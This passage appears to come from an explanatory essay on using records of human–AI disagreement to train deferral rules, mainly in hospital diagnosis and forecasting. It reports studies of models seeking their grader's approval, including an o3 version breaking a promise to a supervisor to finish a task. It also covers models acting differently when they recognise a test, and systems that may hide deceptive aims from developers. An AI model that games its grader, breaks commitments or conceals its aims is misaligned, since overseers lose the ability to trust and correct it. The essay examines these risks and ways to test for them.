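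Some models already comply while objecting, though not often. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports on 100 test items that instructed models to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 openly objected but completed the task in 17 cases and refused in 8. GPT-5 objected but completed the task in 5 cases and refused in 16. Four other models almost never did either. These results are evidence that models can object and still comply, but not that they object more firmly when they are more likely to be right.

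A model can also concede in words without changing its answer. In Lee's tests, one small model, OLMo-2 7B, began about 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. For the compromise to work, the people who keep the record should supply a figure for the strength of an objection, based on past cases of the same type.

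An AI system that objects firmly can also end up controlling the decision if people give in too easily. In the DeepMind study, the AI's verdicts misled raters more than its evidence did, so a system that disagrees should show the image or document behind its objection before it shows how often it has been right. The hospital could test this by measuring how often doctors change their minds after sound objections and after mistaken ones.

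The compromise is least convincing when compliance would cause serious and irreversible harm. If a doctor's order would give a patient a lethal dose, stating disagreement and then obeying is not enough. The system could decline to give the dose and alert another clinician, while allowing authorised staff to switch it off or give the drug themselves. This leaves people in control, but it works only when refusing is not itself harmful. A system that runs a ventilator can't safely respond to a disputed order by doing nothing, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do and who can overrule it.

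## What can go wrong when a system is trained on these records?

A hospital can use its disagreement record to train a deferral rule or the diagnostic model itself. Training makes a system better at whatever the record rewards, which may not be what the hospital wants. The record also describes how people and models behaved in the past, and using it can change how they behave.

### Learning the judge instead of the truth

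If a panel settled the disagreements in a record, training rewards a system for matching the panel's decisions, including its mistakes. Suppose a panel of doctors was wrong in 100 of the 1,000 disputes it settled. A model that always gave the true answer would score 90% against this record, while one that reproduced all the panel's mistakes would score 100%.

The damage depends on whether the panel's mistakes are predictable. If the panel errs at random, nothing in the images predicts which verdicts are wrong, so a model does best by giving the answer that is usually right, and it can end up more accurate than the panel. But if the panel regularly overlooks small tumours in dense tissue, the model will learn to overlook them too. A model can also learn which side the judge tends to take. The radiologist who reviewed the lung-nodule disputes nearly always sided with colleagues, so a system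 trained on those verdicts could score almost perfectly by never following the AI tool.

Any classifier can copy its judge's mistakes like this. A capable language model might also learn what its judge rewards and aim for that, much as a sycophantic model aims to please its user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and point out that it is hard to detect. As long as the judge rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims for the judge's approval acts just like one that aims for the intended result.

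The researchers tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader also changes its behaviour. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which an automated grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too.

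Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
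| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On neutral questions about coding style, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the results changed much less during training.

This study provides only indirect evidence about disagreement records. The grader was an automated program that scores code, most of the tasks were short, and the trend comes from a single training run. Nobody has shown that a model trained on a medical panel's verdicts would learn to represent the panel and choose answers with its approval as the goal. But the study does show that good scores from a grader can't establish what goal a model has learned, and the same limit applies to scores from a panel.

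A hospital can test for both problems using cases where the panel was wrong. It could keep some disputes out of training, including some where the panel dismissed a flag, and find out the truth through biopsies or long follow-up. A model that repeats the panel's mistakes in these cases has learned to predict the panel's verdicts rather than the truth. In the example above, only 100 of the 1,000 disputes would be informative, so the test needs a large set. The hospital could also stop the panel from favouring colleagues by hiding which answer came from the model.

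### When the rule changes the people it relies on

A deferral rule estimates how accurate people will be from records made before the rule was in use. Using the rule changes which cases people see, which can change their accuracy. This is an example of *performative prediction*, in which predictions affect what they predict.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Too Much of the Same*. They first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up only 3.2% of the training data. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays to people, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. A model trained on few examples of a rare condition tends to be less confident about such cases and so defers them. On three other datasets, they removed training examples of one class, and that class then made up a larger share of the deferred cases. In a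 collection of tweets, its share rose from about half to about 90%.

The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. A deferral method had handed all of these images to humans, but the researchers varied the mix. Participants received no feedback. The values marked "about" are derived from the reported averages.

| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on the others | Overall |
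| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worst on whichever class was more common. If we weight the two classes equally, average accuracy hardly differs between the three groups, which fits the study's finding that the mix had no significant effect on its own. People seem to have split their answers too evenly between the classes. Judging from the figures, they called only about 57% of the galaxies smooth in the set that was 90% smooth. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that a long run of identical answers made people doubt themselves, as it can in a multiple-choice exam.

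People can also make the opposite error. They tend to miss what they are looking for when only a few images contain it, as researchers have found in airport security and breast screening. The galaxy study used members of the public and a task with no serious consequences, so we can't tell from it which error radiologists would make. A hospital has to measure this with its own staff.

A deferral rule changes the mix of cases people see, which can mislead a system that keeps retraining. Suppose that, for a certain kind of case, people are right 75% of the time and the model 70%. The rule starts sending these cases to people, and the new mix lowers their accuracy to 65%. After retraining, the rule sends the cases to the model instead. People might now do better with a more balanced mix, but the new records can't show this because people no longer see these cases.

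Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of cases may be uneven, though they did not test this. A hospital could also add ordinary cases to the queue, so that the record keeps gaining answers that don't depend on the deferral rule. But fully balancing 90 cases of one class and 10 of the other takes 80 extra cases, and reviewing them uses up much of the time deferral was meant to save.

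The way a system presents its advice can also change people's answers. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that jointly decides, for each case, whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the model's. Its loss is the error of the final answer plus a penalty for asking. The system learns from a log how these choices turn out, and can adjust to a new penalty without retraining. In three tests, one using records of radiologists working with AI, it did as well as or better than the comparison methods.

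A system can learn from such a log only if the log records what each person saw. If a hospital stores the doctor's answer but not whether the screen showed "cancer, 95%" or only "please check", it can't separate the doctor's judgment from the effect of the display. The log also can't show how doctors would respond to a warning that nobody has tried.

### Old records, new models and tired people

Over time, a record becomes less accurate about both the model and the doctor. The manufacturer updates the model, or someone changes its settings, as in the breast-screening trial that began with a badly set threshold. A hospital can rescore its stored images with the new version, but it can't do the same with a doctor, whose accuracy may change within a single day.

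Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual number. Their simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then tire. After the warm-up, an expert who has handled *n* cases has an accuracy of

*base* + (*peak* − *base*)/(1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*))).

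Here *peak* and *base* are the highest and lowest levels of accuracy, *m* is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between them, and *k* sets how sharply accuracy falls. One of their example curves has a peak of 95%, a base of 50% and a *k* of 0.09. For a shift of 200 cases, *m* is 100, and accuracy is about 94% after 50 cases, 73% after 100 and 51% after 150.

The expert's average accuracy over the whole shift is roughly 73%. If the model is right 80% of the time, a rule based on this average would never defer to the expert, although the expert is more accurate than the model for most of the first 90 cases. A better rule would use the expert early in the shift and save them for the cases where the model is weakest.

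Zhang and colleagues' method accounts for fatigue by giving the deferral system a running count of the cases the person has handled. The system can then send one image to the person and an equally difficult one to the model, depending on how tired the person is. On photographs and medical images, the method was more accurate than existing methods for the same amount of human work. But the researchers simulated fatigue instead of measuring it, and they assumed every case was equally tiring. Deferral systems tend to send people the hard cases, which may be more tiring. A hospital would have to estimate how its own doctors' accuracy changes as they read more cases. To do that, it would need to log the time of each reading and the number of cases the doctor had already read.

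Slower changes, such as a decline in doctors' skills, may matter more. In the DeepMind study of factual claims, raters became more accurate with practice. A deferral rule that takes most cases away from doctors also gives them less practice, so their skills could decline, and new doctors might never develop those skills. If that happened, the old record would overstate how much doctors add, and they would be less able to notice the model's mistakes.

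To check whether doctors are losing skill, a hospital could ask them every few months to read a small set of older images without help. The images should have known outcomes and be new to those doctors. Keeping the sets equally difficult would help separate a loss of skill from a change in the patients. If accuracy fell, the hospital could give doctors more unaided work, even where the model is better today, because they may need those skills when the model fails.

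### Records that contain the answer

Another problem is that a new model run on old cases may have access to information about how they turned out. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In *feature leakage*, the inputs include something nobody knew when the decision was made, such as a patient record that staff updated after the biopsy. In *parametric leakage*, the model learned about the outcome during training, so cleaning the inputs doesn't help.

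Forecasting researchers often test models on past events because waiting for new ones is slow. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways the answers can leak:

- *The choice of questions.* Suppose a test held in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and includes only questions with a known answer. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can't be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave themselves away like this.
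- *Search engines.* A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. The pages may be old, but the ranking can still reflect what happened later.
- *Training cutoffs.* GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, but when told that it was November, it correctly dated a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It may have guessed the date, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.
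- *Related questions.* If a model trains on who won an election before it practises predicting the same party's primary, the first answer helps with the second.

For the first problem, they recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For unreliable cutoffs, they suggest leaving a gap of a few months or using the model's release date instead. Sorting the training questions by date removes some leaks between them, but doesn't reproduce the difficulty of predicting events far ahead.

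A common check for leaks compares how well a model forecasts events from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate a leak where there is none. They tested five leading models only on events that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the events. Information from just before the cutoff helps more with events soon after it than with later ones, so accuracy can fall over time without a leak.

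Even a partial leak can greatly improve a model's score. Let *h* be the forecast a model would give without the leak and *y* the outcome, 0 or 1. Zhang and Stadie assume that the leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*.

If a leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the actual outcome, the remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the original, so the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − *w*)². Suppose the forecast without the leak was 40% and the event happened, which gives a score of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway, to 70%, reduces the score to 0.09. That is 75% of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome, although its forecast still looks uncertain.

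To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same text, but for one copy they added documents containing the outcomes of past events. This had no effect on questions with no added documents. Adding one document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and adding 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

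Leaks are especially harmful in a disagreement record because they improve the model's forecasts most where those forecasts would otherwise have been badly wrong, often on events that surprised people. Suppose people gave an event a 30% chance, a leak raised the model's forecast from 30% to 65%, and the event happened. The record would show that the model disagreed with people and was more accurate, though without the leak both forecasts would have been 30%. A deferral rule trained on many such cases would favor the model when it predicts something surprising, which is where its apparent skill is least reliable.

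Zhang and Stadie argue that a test of past forecasts can still be useful if there is one trustworthy reference, either a similar model that could not have learned the answers or an accurately known cutoff. A known cutoff helps because forecasting skill should change gradually around that date, while memorised answers stop abruptly. For GPT-5.5, they found a sudden drop of 0.078 at its documented cutoff in December 2025, measured against forecasts that related models had made before the events. A different comparison of GPT-5.5 and three other models found no significant drops, but it could have missed modest leaks. For a new record, it is safest to store the human and model forecasts before the event, when neither can know the outcome.

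### Questions nobody can check

In some disagreements, people never learn which side was right, or learn too late for it to matter. For example, they may never find out whether a different plan for AI safety research would have worked better. If a system has usually been right in disputes that people could check, it seems reasonable to trust it on these too, just as a doctor who has handled many ordinary cases well earns some trust in an unusual one.

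*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers deference on a very large scale, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. It argues that avoiding this will become increasingly impractical, and that if there is little time, handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires is probably the best option. It also says that doing so in a hurry would be extremely risky and that gaining more time would be much better.

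If imperfect systems were good enough at improving their own judgment and alignment, each generation could correct the faults of the one before. Redwood Research guesses that, with a good starting point and about a month's lead over outside dangers, the systems would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks. It acknowledges that such a process may not exist or may be very hard to start, and it mostly assumes that someone has separately solved the problem of systems that hide bad intentions.

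### Why a good record may not carry over

A record on checkable questions is good evidence only about similar questions. Predicting next month's inflation or the result of a biopsy doesn't require the kind of judgment needed to choose a research strategy whose results take years to appear. People can collect far more cases like the predictions, so even a very long record may contain little evidence about when to defer on long-term choices.

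The system may also behave differently when it doesn't expect to be scored. Suppose one system always tries to be right, while another tries only when it expects a score. If each would answer 95% of checkable questions correctly, a record of those questions can't help us tell them apart. Someone who thought the first kind was nine times as likely as the second should still think so after seeing a million answers. In the o3 results, what the late version learned about its grader strongly affected whether it kept a promise, so the worry is not just theoretical.

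*How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, by the AI safety researcher Clymer, proposes having AI systems take over safety work from people. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked how people who can't recognise good arguments about AI safety could train a system to produce them. He imagined a funder that holds an essay contest about its own mistakes, with judges who always reward the most reassuring essay. A system trained on their decisions would learn to reassure them. As in the panel example, the system would learn the judges' mistakes, but here there is no biopsy to reveal them.

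Clymer's first answer was to proceed in small steps. A system that faithfully simulated an expert working for three months would build and check one that simulated six months of work, and so on up to decades. The simulated experts would look for errors that might build up along the way. Another commenter objected that several people working for three months can't always replace one person thinking for six, and said that an organisation called Ought had tried roughly this with people and failed.

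Clymer replied that the scheme was only an illustration. He expects systems to gain most of their abilities from tasks with checkable answers, and then to get some training on tasks that are hard to check. The systems would copy how thoughtful people change their minds as they learn more, rather than people's current opinions. Clymer would trust a system to reach conclusions about as good as those of the best human thinkers if it revised its views as reasonably as they do and was not hiding its aims.

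This is a better target than people's present opinions, and we can check part of it. In forecasting, for example, we can measure whether a system's revisions bring its predictions closer to what happens. But where there is no outcome to check against, people still have to judge whether a revision was reasonable, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to those judgments too.

Clymer considers hidden aims the main problem for people to solve, and the debate over them ended without agreement. One commenter asked what developers would do if they caught a system planning to deceive them. Training it not to have such thoughts might only teach it to hide them. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using a second to check whether the deception was gone. The commenter replied that developers often couldn't tell whether they had removed the deception or just the signs of it.

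### Testing across the gap

Redwood Research proposes several tests that would give more relevant evidence than an ordinary record. One is to vary the quality of the supervision during training. A hospital could train one copy of a system on junior doctors' verdicts and another on specialists', then test both against biopsies. If the first copy repeated the junior doctors' mistakes, the hospital would have reason to expect a system trained on specialists' verdicts to repeat the specialists' mistakes. If both did equally well, that would be some evidence that the system had learned more than its judges' opinions. Developers could repeat this with harder and longer tasks to see whether performance holds up as the gap between training and testing grows.

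Another test uses questions that seem impossible to check but have answers the system has not seen. For example, some organisations have unpublished conceptual research, and evaluators could check whether a system reaches or improves on the findings. Forecasting can serve the same purpose if developers leave it out of training. The system would then have to decide for itself how to gather evidence, weigh it and use its resources, and evaluators could later compare its forecasts with what happened.

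The essay also suggests long trial runs. A system that will have five months to work after the handover could first do a one-month project. At 50 times human speed, it would do about four years of work in that month. But people might need years to check that work, and there may be no reliable way to check answers to some philosophical and strategic questions.

Developers can also test whether a set of answers is consistent before anyone knows the truth. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 70% chance of winning it by a landslide has made a mistake, whatever happens. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends such checks because they don't rely on outcomes. They can expose bad reasoning, but passing them doesn't confirm that the reasoning is good, because answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

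All these tests become less informative if a system recognises them. Højmark and colleagues report that a model sometimes recognised that a choice between its grader and its users was a test, and sided with the users for that reason. When this happens, good behaviour on the test is no evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Redwood Research proposes misleading a system about parts of a test to see whether its behaviour changes, but a more capable system will probably be harder to fool.

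Developers can limit their trust in a system to the kinds of question for which tests exist. For example, they could rely on its experiments and forecasts while people still choose the overall strategy, even if this is slower. Redwood Research accepts such partial handovers as a step towards full ones. Even after a full handover, it wants the systems to accept correction from people and to let people decide long-term questions of value, such as how the world should be governed.
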